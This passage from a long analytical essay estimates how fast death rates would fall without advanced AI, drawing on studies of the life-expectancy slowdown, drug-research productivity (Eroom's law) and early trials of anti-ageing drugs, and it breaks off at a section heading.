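*Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?* also reports that raising men's life expectancy from 82 to 83 would require death rates to fall by 9.5%, and raising women's from 88 to 89 would require a fall of 20.3%. The men's figure is close to the 8.6% that the Gompertz rule gives with a slope of 0.09, but the women's figure is harder to accept. It would require a slope of about 0.23, almost twice the top of the range that Vaupel considered realistic for developed countries. The men's figure is safer to use until someone explains the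 difference.

### What cohort forecasts add

Andrade and colleagues studied the slowdown by year of birth instead of by calendar year, using data from 23 rich countries. The last generation they could observe almost completely was born in 1938. For women born between 1900 and 1938, cohort life expectancy in the leading country rose by 0.46 years with each birth year. If that had continued, women born in 1980 would live to 100 on average.

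To see whether the earlier pace will continue, they estimated the remaining death rates of people born between 1939 and 2000 with six forecasting methods. Four of the methods forecast death rates by calendar year and then select the rates that apply to each generation, while the other two forecast each generation's rates directly. All six show a slowdown. In the leading country, the gain in life expectancy falls to between 0.22 and 0.29 years per birth year, which is 37% to 52% below the earlier pace. In the median country, it falls from 0.48 to between 0.20 and 0.27. None of the generations is forecast to live to 100 on average.

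Forecasts of this kind have often been too low, so Andrade and colleagues tested the methods on women born between 1919 and 1938, whose lifespans were already known. The United Nations method was not available for that period. The other five either underestimated life expectancy in the leading country or erred in both directions, with average errors of 0.4 to 2.4 years. The most error-prone method's average error was 79% as large as the gap it later forecast between the old trend and the new one. For the most accurate method, the figure was 13%. Past bias could therefore explain much of the forecast slowdown under some methods, but not all of it under any.

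They then asked what would happen if death rates fell twice as fast as forecast at every age. In Switzerland, which often leads the ranking, the average gain would rise from 0.20 to 0.32 years per birth year, well below the 0.52 for people born between 1900 and 1938. The main reason is that there is little left to gain from preventing child deaths. Slower gains below age five explain 54% of the Swiss slowdown, and slower gains below 20 explain 70%. The slower gains at these ages are observed rather than forecast, since everyone in the study has already turned 20.

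The slowdown in life expectancy at birth is therefore very reliable, but it is largely irrelevant to a mortality baseline because the people who would die during a delay to advanced AI are mostly old. Improvements after age 60 added 0.11 years per birth year for the earlier Swiss generations and are forecast to add 0.09 for the later ones, a much smaller change than the overall slowdown. If death rates fall twice as fast as forecast, that contribution rises to 0.21, almost double the figure for the earlier generations.

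The forecast Swiss gain above age 20, 0.12 years per birth year, corresponds to death rates falling by about 1% a year. The doubled forecast, 0.25 years, corresponds to a fall of about 1.8% a year, which is plausible because Western Europe achieved roughly that rate between 1992 and 2019.

### Where the slowdown is, and where it isn't

National averages can hide regions that are still making progress. For each year, Bonnet and colleagues compared the tenth of Western European regions with the highest life expectancy to the tenth with the lowest. The table shows how many days of life expectancy each group gained per year.

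| Regions | Men, 1992–99 | Men, 2000–09 | Men, 2010–19 | Women, 1992–99 | Women, 2000–09 | Women, 2010–19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest region | 64 | 85 | 96 | 56 | 45 | 48 |
| Top tenth | 90 | 97 | 77 | 60 | 66 | 44 |
| Average | 101 | 100 | 65 | 72 | 68 | 40 |
| Bottom tenth | 129 | 106 | 59 | 94 | 75 | 39 |

Until about 2005, the regions with the lowest life expectancy gained fastest and the gap narrowed. Since then their gains have more than halved, and the leading regions have pulled away. Progress has been stable in the record-holding region, particularly for men, but in the top tenth of regions as a whole, women's gains fell by about a quarter between the 1990s and the 2010s. Bonnet and colleagues call progress in the leading regions remarkably stable, but the change among women is better described as a mild slowdown.

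The leading group also changes from year to year. Bonnet and colleagues report that the regions that led in the 1990s have since slowed, and that the leading group's gains look stable only when other regions can replace them. Western inner London rose from 132nd to first in male life expectancy between 2005 and 2019. Some of that rise may come from migration, because London has attracted highly educated people with well-paid jobs, who tend to live longer wherever they are. The leading regions still show that death rates can keep falling in places that already have some of the lowest in the world, but their gains may overstate how fast the rest of the population could follow.

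The slowdown is concentrated among people aged 55 to 74. For women of these ages, the chance of dying fell by 2.1% a year in the 1990s but by only 0.7% in the 2010s, and for men the decline slowed from 2.0% to 1.2% a year. At ages 75 to 84, the decline stayed at about 1.5% a year for women and sped up slightly for men, and at ages 35 to 54 it sped up slightly for both. By the end of the period, the chance of dying between 55 and 74 was increasing for men in parts of eastern Germany and for women in parts of western Germany.

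This pattern doesn't fit the idea that life expectancy is nearing a biological limit. Such a limit should have slowed progress first among the oldest people, whose deaths are hardest to prevent, but the slowdown came among people in their late fifties, sixties and early seventies. Bonnet and colleagues point to smoking, alcohol, poor diet and inactivity, the lasting effects of the upheaval in eastern Germany after 1990, and the weak economy after the 2008 financial crisis. Governments can do something about most of these. However, the data stop at age 84, so they can't rule out a limit that affects only people aged 90 or 95.

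### Does a slowdown mean a ceiling?

Olshansky calls the limit "a glass ceiling, not a brick wall". His critics mostly agree with him about the past. *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?* reports that the biologist Steven Austad, who bet him in 2000 that the first person to reach 150 had already been born, calls the study compelling. But Austad says it doesn't affect the bet, because both men always assumed that living to 150 would take a breakthrough against ageing. The campaigner Aubrey de Grey objects that the study gives no reason to think such a breakthrough is implausible. William Mair told the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health that he worries readers will take the study as a reason not to fund work towards one. None of the three argues that ordinary medicine will soon restore the old pace.

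Another reply to Olshansky is that people have repeatedly predicted limits to life expectancy that were later exceeded, as Oeppen and Vaupel documented. This counts for less against him than against his predecessors. In 1990 he thought it highly unlikely that average life expectancy for men and women together would exceed 85. Japanese women passed 85 long ago, but according to Okada and Nishiura, the Japanese average for both sexes was 84.75 years in 2020 and 84.11 in 2022, so his forecast has come close to failing in Japan but has not failed.

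The pessimism of the 1960s, just before deaths from heart disease began their long fall, is the better precedent. It shows that a slowdown can end but not when this one will, so a sensible baseline treats a third wave of progress as possible without assuming it in the central case.

A new record for the longest human life would be poor evidence that medicine had begun to slow ageing. *Probabilistic forecasting of maximum human lifespan by 2100 using Bayesian population projections* (Pearce and Raftery, 2021) finds that the chance of dying each year stays at about 50% after age 110, instead of rising further. It puts the chance that somebody will break the record of 122 years before 2100 at over 99%, and the chance that somebody will reach 130 by then at 13%. These forecasts rely on more people reaching 110, without any fall in death rates after that age.

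The average person also lives less long than existing medicine allows. According to *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?*, by 2014 life expectancy among the richest 1% of Americans was 89 for women and 87 for men, about 10 and 15 years longer than among the poorest 1%. Some of that difference exists because illness makes people poor, so raising everyone's income would not close all of it. But it suggests that a country could gain several years of life expectancy without new drugs if more of its people lived as its healthiest citizens already do.

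### What official projections assume

Governments and the United Nations need a central forecast for pensions and population planning, and they make it largely by extending recent trends. Since 2015, the UN has used a statistical method that gives a range of possible future life expectancies for each country. Andrade and colleagues calculated that under its latest projections, from 2024, cohort life expectancy for people born between 1939 and 2000 rises by 0.23 years per birth year in the leading country and 0.20 in the median one. Of the six methods they compared, the UN's falls furthest below the old trend for the first twenty of those birth years.

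The UN's figures include gains from child deaths that countries have already prevented. In Switzerland, improvements before age 20 add about 0.08 years to life expectancy per birth year. If they add as much elsewhere, the UN's projections leave 0.12 to 0.15 years for adults, which means adult death rates fall by roughly 1.0% to 1.2% a year. British statisticians assume almost the same rate, 1.1%, for ages up to 90.

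Both forecasts are fairly close to recent experience. In the 2010s, life expectancy in the average Western European region rose by 40 days a year for women and 65 for men, which under the Gompertz rule means death rates fell by about 1.0% and 1.6% a year. By 2018–19 the gains had fallen to 35 and 55 days, or 0.9% and 1.4%. An official forecast of about 1.1% therefore implies that the slowdown of the 2010s is permanent but won't get worse.

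The agreement between the two forecasts is weaker evidence than it looks, because both extend the slow gains of the 2010s. If that decade was unusually bad, both forecasts will be too low, as most of the older methods' forecasts were for women born between 1919 and 1938.

### Three baselines to 2050 and 2100

Serious forecasts of how fast death rates will fall in rich countries range from about 0.5% to 1.9% a year. The table applies three rates from 2026 onwards and converts them into life expectancy using the Gompertz rule with a slope of 0.09. The last column starts from Olshansky's estimate that 5.1% of women reach 100 and assumes that death rates fall equally fast at every age.

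| Baseline | Yearly fall | Where the rate comes from | Death rates in 2050 | Death rates in 2100 | Life expectancy gained by 2050 | Life expectancy gained by 2100 | Women reaching 100 at death rates of 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.5% | Britain's low variant; close to Olshansky's limits on survival to 100 | 89% of today's | 69% | 1.3 years | 4.1 years | 13% |
| Middle | 1.1% | Britain's main projection; UN projections, from the gains in Andrade and colleagues | 77% | 44% | 3.0 years | 9.1 years | 27% |
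| Fast | 1.9% | Britain's high variant; Western Europe in 1992–2019, from Bonnet and colleagues | 63% | 24% | 5.1 years | 15.8 years | 49% |

If progress is slower at the oldest ages, as British statisticians assume, the middle and fast rows overstate the gains, especially the share of women reaching 100. On the middle baseline, that share (last column) would be almost twice the 15% that Olshansky thinks most countries will never exceed without a treatment for ageing.

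Death rates could fall faster or slower than any row assumes. Among older Japanese women they fell by about 2.3% a year for half a century, and a bad enough pandemic or war could leave death rates higher in 2050 than they are now. A steady rate is also a simplification, because progress has come in waves. An analyst who expects a third wave could use the middle rate until it begins and the fast rate afterwards.

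These rows describe countries that already have good health care. If poorer countries closed the gap in health care over thirty years, world death rates would fall about 0.6% a year faster than in the middle baseline, or 1.7% a year in total. In 2050 they would then be 66% of today's instead of 77%. For a world baseline, whether poorer countries close that gap matters almost as much as whether rich countries follow the middle path or the fast one.

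## The falling output of drug research per dollar

Drugs account for about a third of the rise in American life expectancy between 1990 and 2015. A baseline that extends past trends assumes new drugs will keep adding to life expectancy at a similar rate, but companies now spend far more on research for each new drug than they did in the 1950s. Whether this rising cost slows the fall in death rates depends on how long spending can keep growing and how many deaths a typical new drug prevents.

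### From research money to an approved drug

Most drug projects begin with a target, usually a protein that seems to drive a disease. Chemists look for a molecule that acts on the target, adjust it so the body can absorb and tolerate it, and test it in cells and animals. If it passes, doctors test it in people in three phases before a regulator decides whether the company may sell it. BIO, the American biotechnology industry's trade association, followed thousands of projects between 2011 and 2020 and published the average time projects spent in each stage and the share that advanced to the next.

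| Stage | What it tests | Average time | Share that move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | Safety and dose, in a few dozen people | 2.3 years | 52% |
| Phase II | First evidence that the drug works, in patients | 3.6 years | 29% |
| Phase III | Benefit over a placebo or an existing treatment, in large groups | 3.3 years | 58% |
| Regulatory review | Whether the benefits justify the risks | 1.3 years | 91% |

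Multiplying the shares gives a success rate of about 8% for drugs that enter trials, and the times add up to 10.5 years. *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling*, a 2026 review, gives a success rate of about 10% and a total time of 10 to 15 years. Phase II has the highest failure rate of any stage, about 71%, because this is where researchers first learn whether a molecule that helped mice also helps patients.

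The review attributes about 75% of the cost of a new drug to failures. If the success rate doubled from 10% to 20%, companies would pay for four failures per approved drug instead of nine. The cost per drug would fall by about 40% if each failure still cost the same.

### Eroom's law

In 2012 Jack Scannell, then an investment analyst, and three colleagues described a long decline in the output of drug research per dollar. They called it Eroom's law, reversing the name in Moore's law, the observation that computer chips improve exponentially. They divided the number of new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved each year by the industry's inflation-adjusted research spending. They counted new molecular entities, which are drugs with an active ingredient the FDA had not approved before, and new biologics, which are made in living cells.

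Drug research output per dollar halved about every nine years from 1950 to 2010. That amounts to a hundredfold fall over the sixty years, the figure given in Scannell's later essay for the OECD, *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*.

The FDA approved 1,222 new drugs between 1950 and 2008, about 21 a year, and approved about as many in a typical year at the end of that period as it had fifty years earlier. Output per dollar fell because annual research spending grew to about $50 billion. For a mortality baseline, the hundredfold decline is much less alarming than it sounds, because patients benefit from the drugs regardless of what the research cost.

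The decline is still puzzling because research tools improved enormously over the same period. Scannell and Bosley (2016) list some of the gains in *When Quality Beats Quantity*. The number of drug-like molecules chemists could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold during the 1980s and 1990s. DNA sequencing has become more than a billion times faster since the 1970s, and working out a protein's structure by X-ray now takes less than a thousandth of the labour it took fifty years ago. Either something outweighed these gains or they were worth less than they seemed.

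### Testing the four proposed causes

One of the four causes Scannell's group proposed is the "better than the Beatles" problem. A new drug has to compete with every good old one, much as a new songwriter would have to compete with the Beatles if their whole catalogue were free and nobody tired of it. After a patent expires, generic copies work just as well and often end up at around 10% of the original price. Generics rose from about a third of American prescriptions in 1994 to more than 90% today. Companies therefore move away from the diseases they have already learned to treat. Researchers discovered nearly all of today's antibiotics before 1970 and nearly all antidepressants by the early 1990s.

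Of the four causes, this one best fits the shape of the decline, because the stock of cheap drugs only grows, which makes research a little harder every year. It is also partly good news for the baseline, because old drugs keep preventing deaths after they make new ones unprofitable. They could prevent more, since many patients who need them still don't take them.

The "cautious regulator" problem is that safety rules tighten after each scandal and rarely loosen. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects, Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendment, which made companies prove that drugs work. Drug output per research dollar was already falling in the 1950s, so the law alone cannot explain the trend, but a gradual tightening of rules might explain part of it. In Lubroth's *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, a recent interview, Scannell says he would now rename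 this cause, because regulators' caution probably reflects what society wants. Few people would go back to the 1950s, when doctors experimented on patients in ways that would horrify people today.

The "throw money at it" tendency is drug companies' habit of responding to problems by adding staff and money. They could afford this while returns on research were unusually high. In the early 1960s the industry's net income was about twice its research spending, but it is now less than its research spending. Returns began to fall around 2000 and have probably been below the cost of capital in recent years. If easy money had driven the decline in output per dollar, costs should have stopped rising some time after returns fell, and they did level off about a decade later. The timing fits this explanation, but other things changed in those years too.

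The last cause is a bias towards basic research and brute force, meaning too much faith that screening huge numbers of molecules against a single protein will produce drugs that work in people. The best evidence for it is that clinical success rates did not improve in fifty years. If the new tools had picked better candidates, a larger share should have survived trials. Scannell and Bosley cite evidence that candidates fail more often now than in the 1970s. Harder diseases could also explain this, so we cannot use failure rates alone to separate this cause from the Beatles problem.

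### How well laboratory tests predict human results

Scannell has since concentrated on why candidates that do well in the laboratory fail in people. Scannell and Bosley describe drug research as a series of decisions, each of which lets through some good candidates and some bad ones. Suppose one candidate in a thousand is good, and three tests in a row each pass half of the good ones and 5% of the bad ones. Each test multiplies the odds that a surviving candidate is good by ten, so about half of the final survivors are good. If each test instead passes 10% of the bad ones, it multiplies the odds by only five, and about one final survivor in nine is good. Small flaws in every test therefore combine to produce a very high failure rate at the end.

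"When Quality Beats Quantity" measures a test's quality by its predictive validity, the correlation between its results and what happens in patients. A test that ranks molecules exactly as a trial in people would has a correlation of 1, and a useless one has a correlation of 0. The paper's main result is that a change of 0.1 in this correlation can offset a tenfold or even hundredfold change in the number of molecules a laboratory can screen.

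A simple version of their model, in which scores follow a normal distribution, shows why the result is plausible. The best of 1,000 candidates scores on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean on the test. If test scores have a correlation of 0.5 with quality in patients, its expected quality is half as high, at 1.62 standard deviations above the mean. With a correlation of 0.4, the best candidate would need a test score of 4.05 to have the same expected quality, and a laboratory would have to screen more than 20,000 molecules to find one. Extra screening helps so little because the best score rises very slowly with the number of molecules.

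Scannell and Bosley suggest that the average test has got worse over time because companies stopped needing the best ones. Animal tests for bacterial infections and high blood pressure predicted human results well, so companies used them to find excellent drugs and then had no commercial reason to keep using them. Researchers still work on advanced solid cancers and Alzheimer's disease partly because nobody has good tests for them. In 2018, around 1,500 cancer compounds were in human trials. According to Scannell, nearly everyone involved believes the cell and animal tests used to choose them are inadequate.

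This part of the argument is a hypothesis. The mathematics shows how much predictive validity would matter, but companies almost never measure it directly, because they would have to give patients drugs that had failed in the laboratory. Scannell also has a stake in the hypothesis, since he ran a consultancy on the quality of disease models and later co-founded a company that develops drugs for neurodegeneration. Still, the hypothesis explains why better tools did not make drug research more productive, and what happened after 2010.

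### What changed around 2010

The decline stopped soon after the data in the 2012 article end. In *Breaking Eroom's Law* (2020), Michael Ringel and others at the Boston Consulting Group found that costs per drug had stabilised. Pande, Richardson and Conde (2020) call the change exciting in *Journal Club*, a discussion published by a venture capital firm that invests in biotechnology. Scannell is less enthusiastic, saying that the number of drugs per dollar has been flat since 2010 and that things have stopped getting worse without obviously getting better.

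The FDA's drug centre approved 50 new drugs in 2024 and 46 in 2025, roughly double the 20 to 30 a year that were usual before 2010. Members of PhRMA, the association of large drug companies, have lately spent roughly $100 billion a year on research. That is about 20% more drugs per dollar than in 2008, when there were 21 approvals and members spent $50 billion, and perhaps 70% more after adjusting for inflation. The comparison overstates the improvement, because 2008 had unusually few approvals and many new drugs now come from small companies outside the association, whose spending these figures leave out.

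A typical new drug also has fewer patients than before. Genetic methods help researchers identify which patients share a disease mechanism, and for rare diseases caused by a single faulty gene, researchers can build laboratory tests that predict human results fairly well. These methods have helped much less with common diseases such as heart disease, which rarely have such a simple cause. If the number of drugs doubles while the number of patients per drug halves, about as many people benefit as before. Treating a doubling of approvals as a doubling of medical progress would therefore overestimate how fast death rates would fall without advanced AI.

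### What one new drug costs

Published estimates of the cost of a new drug range from $161 million to $4.54 billion, according to *The Millennia-Long Development of Drugs Associated with the 80-Year-Old Artificial Intelligence Story*. The estimates vary with the drugs and data used. Joseph DiMasi and colleagues (2016) used confidential data on 106 products from ten large companies. Olivier Wouters and colleagues (2020) used only public accounts, which covered 63 of the 355 drugs that the FDA approved between 2009 and 2018. The research institute RAND (2025) estimated the cost of 38 drugs that the FDA approved in 2019.

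| Estimate | Drugs covered | Median cost | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiMasi and colleagues | 106, from ten large companies | – | about $2.8 billion |
| Wouters and colleagues | 63, mostly from small and mid-sized companies | $985 million | $1.34 billion |
| RAND | 38 | $708 million | $1.3 billion |

*Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)* suggests two reasons why DiMasi's figure is twice Wouters's. Large companies may run more expensive trials, and DiMasi assumed that fewer drugs succeed at each stage, which raises the cost of failures per successful drug. The median cost in Wouters's sample also varied by type of drug, from $766 million for neurological drugs to $2.8 billion for drugs against cancer and immune diseases.

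All three also add the cost of capital, the return that investors could have earned elsewhere while they waited. It makes up between a third and a half of the total in most studies. A dollar spent ten years before approval counts as $2.71 at a yearly return of 10.5% and $1.97 at 7%, so two analysts with the same spending data can differ by more than a third on the cost of early spending. The choice between mean and median matters as much, since a few very expensive drugs pull the mean up.

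These figures are of little use for predicting future death rates, because they measure the average cost of an approval and not its value to patients. But they show that a trend in cost per drug is only as reliable as the method used to estimate it. A series that switched methods halfway could show costs doubling when actual costs had not changed.

### Years of life per unit of research

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues compare research effort with results in several fields, including computer chips, farm crops and medicine. This is closer to what is needed for a mortality baseline. The figures below come from the 2017 working paper.

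For new drugs, Bloom and colleagues find a slower decline than Eroom's law. Research productivity fell elevenfold between 1970 and 2007, then recovered to about a fifth of its 1970 level by 2014. Overall, it halved roughly every 20 years. Their estimate differs partly because they include the years after 2010, and partly because they divide spending by the wages of skilled workers instead of by general prices. Those wages rise faster than prices, so the same rise in spending counts as a smaller increase in research.

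They then replace the count of drugs with years of life saved from a particular disease:

years of life saved = share of deaths due to the disease × years lost per death × percentage fall in its death rate

This result follows from a constant hazard, but it is also approximately true for realistic death rates. The estimates for Japan in 1985 were made with the same calculation, using a complete cure instead of a percentage fall.

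Bloom and colleagues measured research effort by counting publications on each disease in PubMed, the main database of medical research, and separately by counting only those that reported clinical trials. They measured progress against cancer by five-year survival after diagnosis among people aged 50 and over, from 1975 to 2006, and progress against heart disease by the death rate at ages 55 to 64, from 1968 to 2011. The last column of the table shows the change in years of life saved annually, which is the change in effort multiplied by the change in productivity.

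| Disease and measure of effort | Research effort | Productivity | Years to halve | Years of life saved annually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cancers, publications | × 3.5 | ÷ 1.2 | 116 | × 2.9 |
| All cancers, trials | × 14.1 | ÷ 4.8 | 12 | × 2.9 |
| Breast cancer, publications | × 5.9 | ÷ 8.2 | 11 | × 0.7 |
| Breast cancer, trials | × 16.3 | ÷ 22.6 | 7 | × 0.7 |
| Heart disease, publications | × 5.1 | ÷ 5.3 | 19 | × 1.0 |
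| Heart disease, trials | × 24.2 | ÷ 25.3 | 10 | × 1.0 |

Research productivity fell in every row, but annual gains against heart disease were as large at the end of the four decades as at the beginning. Annual gains against cancer nearly tripled, although they peaked around 1990 and had fallen by about 40% by the 2000s. Productivity per cancer trial rose until the mid-1980s and then fell steeply, so research in a field can get easier before it gets harder. Each published cancer trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, and with just over one in 2006.

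The measures have weaknesses that bias them in different directions. Medical journals have multiplied, so the growing number of papers may overstate the growth in research. Screening finds cancers earlier, which lengthens survival after diagnosis even for patients who die at the same age as they would have without it. Much of the fall in heart disease deaths came from prevention, including people quitting smoking, so dividing the whole fall by the number of trials overstates what the research achieved.

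One of these economists is Charles Jones, whose model of AI risk keeps the death rate at 1% forever in the world without AI. In the paper on ideas, he and his co-authors treat steady gains in life expectancy as normal. They put the American gain since 1950 at 1.8 years per decade and see no sign of a slowdown. Life expectancy stalled after 2014, so that last point is out of date, but steady gains are still a more plausible assumption about a world without AI than the newer paper's constant death rate.

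### What falling productivity does to a baseline

The arithmetic behind all this is short:

research output = research effort × research productivity

If productivity halves every nine years, it falls by about 7.4% a year, and effort has to grow by 8% a year to hold output steady. If it halves every 20 years, effort has to grow by only 3.5% a year. *Draft for comment*, an online essay on the Bloom paper, makes the general point that falling productivity does not by itself imply stagnation. Effort may grow fast enough to make up for it, as it did in drug research for sixty years.

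Spending on drug research could hardly grow forever at the 8% a year needed to offset Eroom's law. At that rate, $100 billion of spending would reach about $630 billion by 2050, and in an economy growing at 2% a year it would take up almost four times as large a share of income as it does today. The table compares the output of drug research in 2050 with today's if spending grows more slowly.

| Productivity after 2026 | Effort stays constant | Effort grows 3% a year |
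|---|---|---|
| Stays flat, as since 2010 | 100% | 203% |
| Halves every 20 years, as in 1970–2015 | 44% | 88% |
| Halves every nine years, as in 1950–2010 | 16% | 32% |

These differences in output lead to smaller differences in how fast death rates fall. On the middle baseline, death rates in rich countries fall by 1.1% a year. Drugs supply about 0.4 points of that if they contribute the same share as they did in the United States between 1990 and 2015. The yearly fall would then be about 0.8% with output at 16% of today's, and about 1.5% with output at 203%. Both are well inside the range of Britain's official projections, 0.5% to 1.9%.

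The effect would come even later than this suggests. A drug that enters trials in 2026 will typically reach patients in the late 2030s, and doctors will take years more to prescribe it widely. A collapse in research today would therefore affect death rates mainly in the second half of a long delay to advanced AI, and a delay of a year or two would end before the effect was visible.

### Approvals and lives saved

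Drug approvals vary greatly in value, but the calculations so far treat them as roughly equal. Scannell points out that most new drugs bring marginal gains, while a few change medicine. In *Cancer medicines* he notes that a few very big drugs also earn a disproportionate share of the industry's profits. Because so much depends on rare successes, the average over any ten years is a poor guide to the next ten.

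The clearest recent example is the class of drugs that imitate GLP-1, a gut hormone that lowers blood sugar and appetite. The FDA approved the first of them in 2005 for diabetes. Semaglutide was one of the 46 new drugs it approved in 2017. The best evidence that semaglutide prevents deaths in people without diabetes came only in 2023, from the SELECT trial of 17,604 people aged 45 or over who were overweight and had heart or blood vessel disease. Over an average of about 40 months, 4.3% of those on semaglutide died, compared with 5.2% of those on placebo, a 19% lower death rate.

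If people like those in the trial accounted for one in five deaths in a rich country, and all of them took the drug, deaths there would fall by nearly 4%, as much as in three and a half years of progress on the middle baseline. Eroom's law is based on the number of new drugs approved, so this drug counts the same as a treatment for a disease with 500 patients. Its benefit to heart patients adds nothing to the count, because the FDA had already approved the molecule for diabetes.

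The real effect will be smaller. More than a quarter of the patients on semaglutide stopped taking it before the trial ended, and many people who qualify cannot afford it. The finding on deaths is also less certain than the trial's main result, a 20% cut in heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths combined. The fall in cardiovascular deaths alone narrowly missed statistical significance, so under the trial's rules the researchers could make no formal claim about deaths from all causes.

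The usual counts also leave out vaccines, because a separate centre at the FDA approves them. The 50 or so approvals a year therefore exclude the COVID-19 vaccines, which were probably the most valuable medical products of the past decade. Sewers, tobacco taxes and nurses who persuade patients to take blood pressure pills also lower death rates, but they aren't counted. A baseline built on drug approvals would miss most of what has lowered death rates and make the fall in productivity look far more worrying than it is.

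### AI already in the laboratory

Conventional progress includes the contribution of today's AI, so an analyst has to decide how much AI to count in the baseline. This is hard because, as Scannell notes, people now use the word AI for statistics and computational chemistry that drug companies have used for decades, throughout the period when productivity was falling. Any trend fitted to past death rates already includes the effect of several generations of computing.

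He expects current AI tools to help with chemistry and to have a modest overall effect in the near term. The slowest steps in drug research depend on biological data, which are scarce and unreliable for the remaining diseases. Better algorithms cannot make up for poor data. Training AI on poor disease models, he says, "simply increases the number of wrong answers you can generate per second". He is more hopeful about companies that start from human data and use AI to get more out of it. He finds the wilder optimism about AI in drug research preposterous, which probably includes Amodei's forecast of a century of progress in a decade. But his argument is about today's systems and similar ones, while Amodei's is about systems that could design better disease models themselves.

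In 2024 Madura Jayatunga and colleagues at the Boston Consulting Group counted the molecules that companies had discovered with the help of AI and tested in people. In Phase I, 21 of 24 succeeded, well above the usual 52%. In Phase II, four of ten succeeded, compared with the usual 29%. Phase I mostly tests whether a drug is safe and behaves well in the body, which is largely a matter of chemistry, so the larger improvement in Phase I fits Scannell's argument. With only ten drugs, though, the true Phase II rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%.

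Rentosertib, a drug for a fatal scarring of the lungs, is the best-known case, because the company Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the target and to design the molecule. In 2025 Insilico published results from a 12-week Phase II trial of 71 patients in China. Lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the highest-dose group and fell by 20 in the placebo group. The trial was too small and short to show whether patients live longer. Zasocitinib, which chemists designed with heavy use of computer simulation, succeeded in Phase III in late 2025. It treats psoriasis, a skin disease, so it will do little to lower death rates.

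Existing AI could raise the baseline for years even if nobody trained a more capable system. In the interview, Scannell borrows a comparison with the electrification of American factories. Owners first replaced one big steam engine with one big electric motor, left the belts and shafts in place, and saw little change in output. The large gains came over the next 20 or 30 years, as they rebuilt the factories around small motors at each workstation. If drug companies are at a similar early stage, much of the benefit of today's AI is still to come, and it would come even without advanced AI. An analyst who credits all future AI-assisted drugs to advanced AI would then overstate the harm from delaying it.

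### Public research money

Governments pay for much of the early science that companies later turn into drugs. The largest funder is the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), with a budget of about $48 billion a year. The Trump administration proposed cutting that budget by about 40% for 2026, but Congress kept it roughly level.

The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2025 that a permanent 10% cut in the NIH's funding of early research would eventually mean about 4.5% fewer new drugs, or two a year, and that the full effect would take around three decades. If the effect is proportional, a 40% cut would mean about 18% fewer new drugs. Drugs contribute 0.4 points to the yearly fall in death rates, so the cut would slow that fall by less than 0.1 points, and not until the 2050s.

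The loss may well be larger. Pierre Azoulay and colleagues identified the grants the NIH would not have made if its budget had been 40% smaller, and found in 2025 that more than half of the drugs approved since 2000 have patents that cite research from those grants. That is an upper limit on the share of drugs that would have been lost, since a citation does not prove that the drug depended on the research, and somebody else might have paid for the work. The NIH also pays for studies of diet, smoking and the best use of old drugs, which a count of new drugs leaves out.

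More money would not necessarily help in proportion either, because research productivity is falling. Scannell's analysis suggests that spending on better disease models might be an exception. Companies invest too little in these models because a rival can copy the target as soon as early trial results appear, without having paid for the model that found it. A public funder does not need to recover its costs. If it paid for models that predicted human results slightly better, every company that used them would waste fewer trials, and AI tools that learn from the same data would improve.

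## The chance of a treatment for ageing without advanced AI

Research budgets, falling productivity and today's AI tools could each change the yearly fall in death rates by a few tenths of a percentage point. A treatment for ageing, meaning a therapy that slows or reverses the processes behind many age-related diseases at once, could change it far more. Nobody has yet shown that such a therapy works in people.

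On the middle baseline, death rates in rich countries fall 1.1% a year, and life expectancy takes about 40 years to rise by five years. A treatment that halved death rates at every age would add almost eight years, as much as 63 years of progress at that rate, and one that added 20 years would match more than 160 years of it. Past death rates contain no example of such a treatment, so an analyst cannot infer its chance from them and has to estimate it separately. Even a low chance matters, because a 15% chance of a treatment that added 20 years by 2050 would add 3.0 years of life expectancy on average, as much as the middle baseline adds by then.

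### Drugs that imitate scarcity

Most laboratory animals live longer if they eat less. Proteins that sense nutrients push cells to grow when food is plentiful, and when it is scarce, cells put more resources into repair. Several drugs act on these sensors and make the body respond as if food were short. Rapamycin, which transplant patients take to stop their immune systems rejecting a new organ, blocks a sensor called mTOR.

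In 2009 David Harrison and colleagues gave rapamycin to mice aged 600 days, the equivalent of about 60 human years. The age by which 90% of the animals had died rose by 14% in females and 9% in males. A 2014 study by the same testing programme used higher doses from nine months of age and raised median lifespan by 26% in females and 23% in males.

*No limit to maximal lifespan in humans* (Blagosklonny, 2021) argues that rapamycin slows ageing itself. It cites an experiment on cancer-prone mice in which rapamycin lowered the Gompertz slope 1.8-fold and raised maximum lifespan by 12.4%. If a drug lowered the human slope by that much from age 60, a 60-year-old would live another 33 years on average instead of 23 or 24. But the mice's average lifespan rose only modestly, so their mortality probably started higher but rose more slowly. Rapamycin also delays cancer, which kills a larger share of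 laboratory mice than of people.

Trials in people have been small or disappointing. In 2019 a drug related to rapamycin, from the company resTORbio, failed to prevent respiratory illness in a Phase III trial of people aged 65 and over. The PEARL trial, published in 2025, compared weekly rapamycin with a placebo for 48 weeks, and 114 people finished it. The drug appeared safe but did not significantly change the main outcome, the amount of fat around the organs. Researchers are also testing rapamycin in pet dogs. Because dogs live shorter lives, an effect on survival would show up within a few years.

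Metformin, a common diabetes drug, acts on a different energy sensor, and the evidence for it is weaker. In a 2013 study it lengthened male mice's lives by about 5%, but it later had no significant effect in a larger American testing programme. In 2024 researchers in China reported that 40 months of metformin slowed several signs of ageing in male monkeys, but they did not measure how long the animals lived. American researchers have designed a six-year trial of metformin, called TAME, in about 3,000 people aged 65 to 79. The drug's patent expired long ago, so no company would profit from the result. In 2025, a decade after proposing the trial, its organisers still had not raised the money to run it.

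### Clearing out old cells, or resetting them

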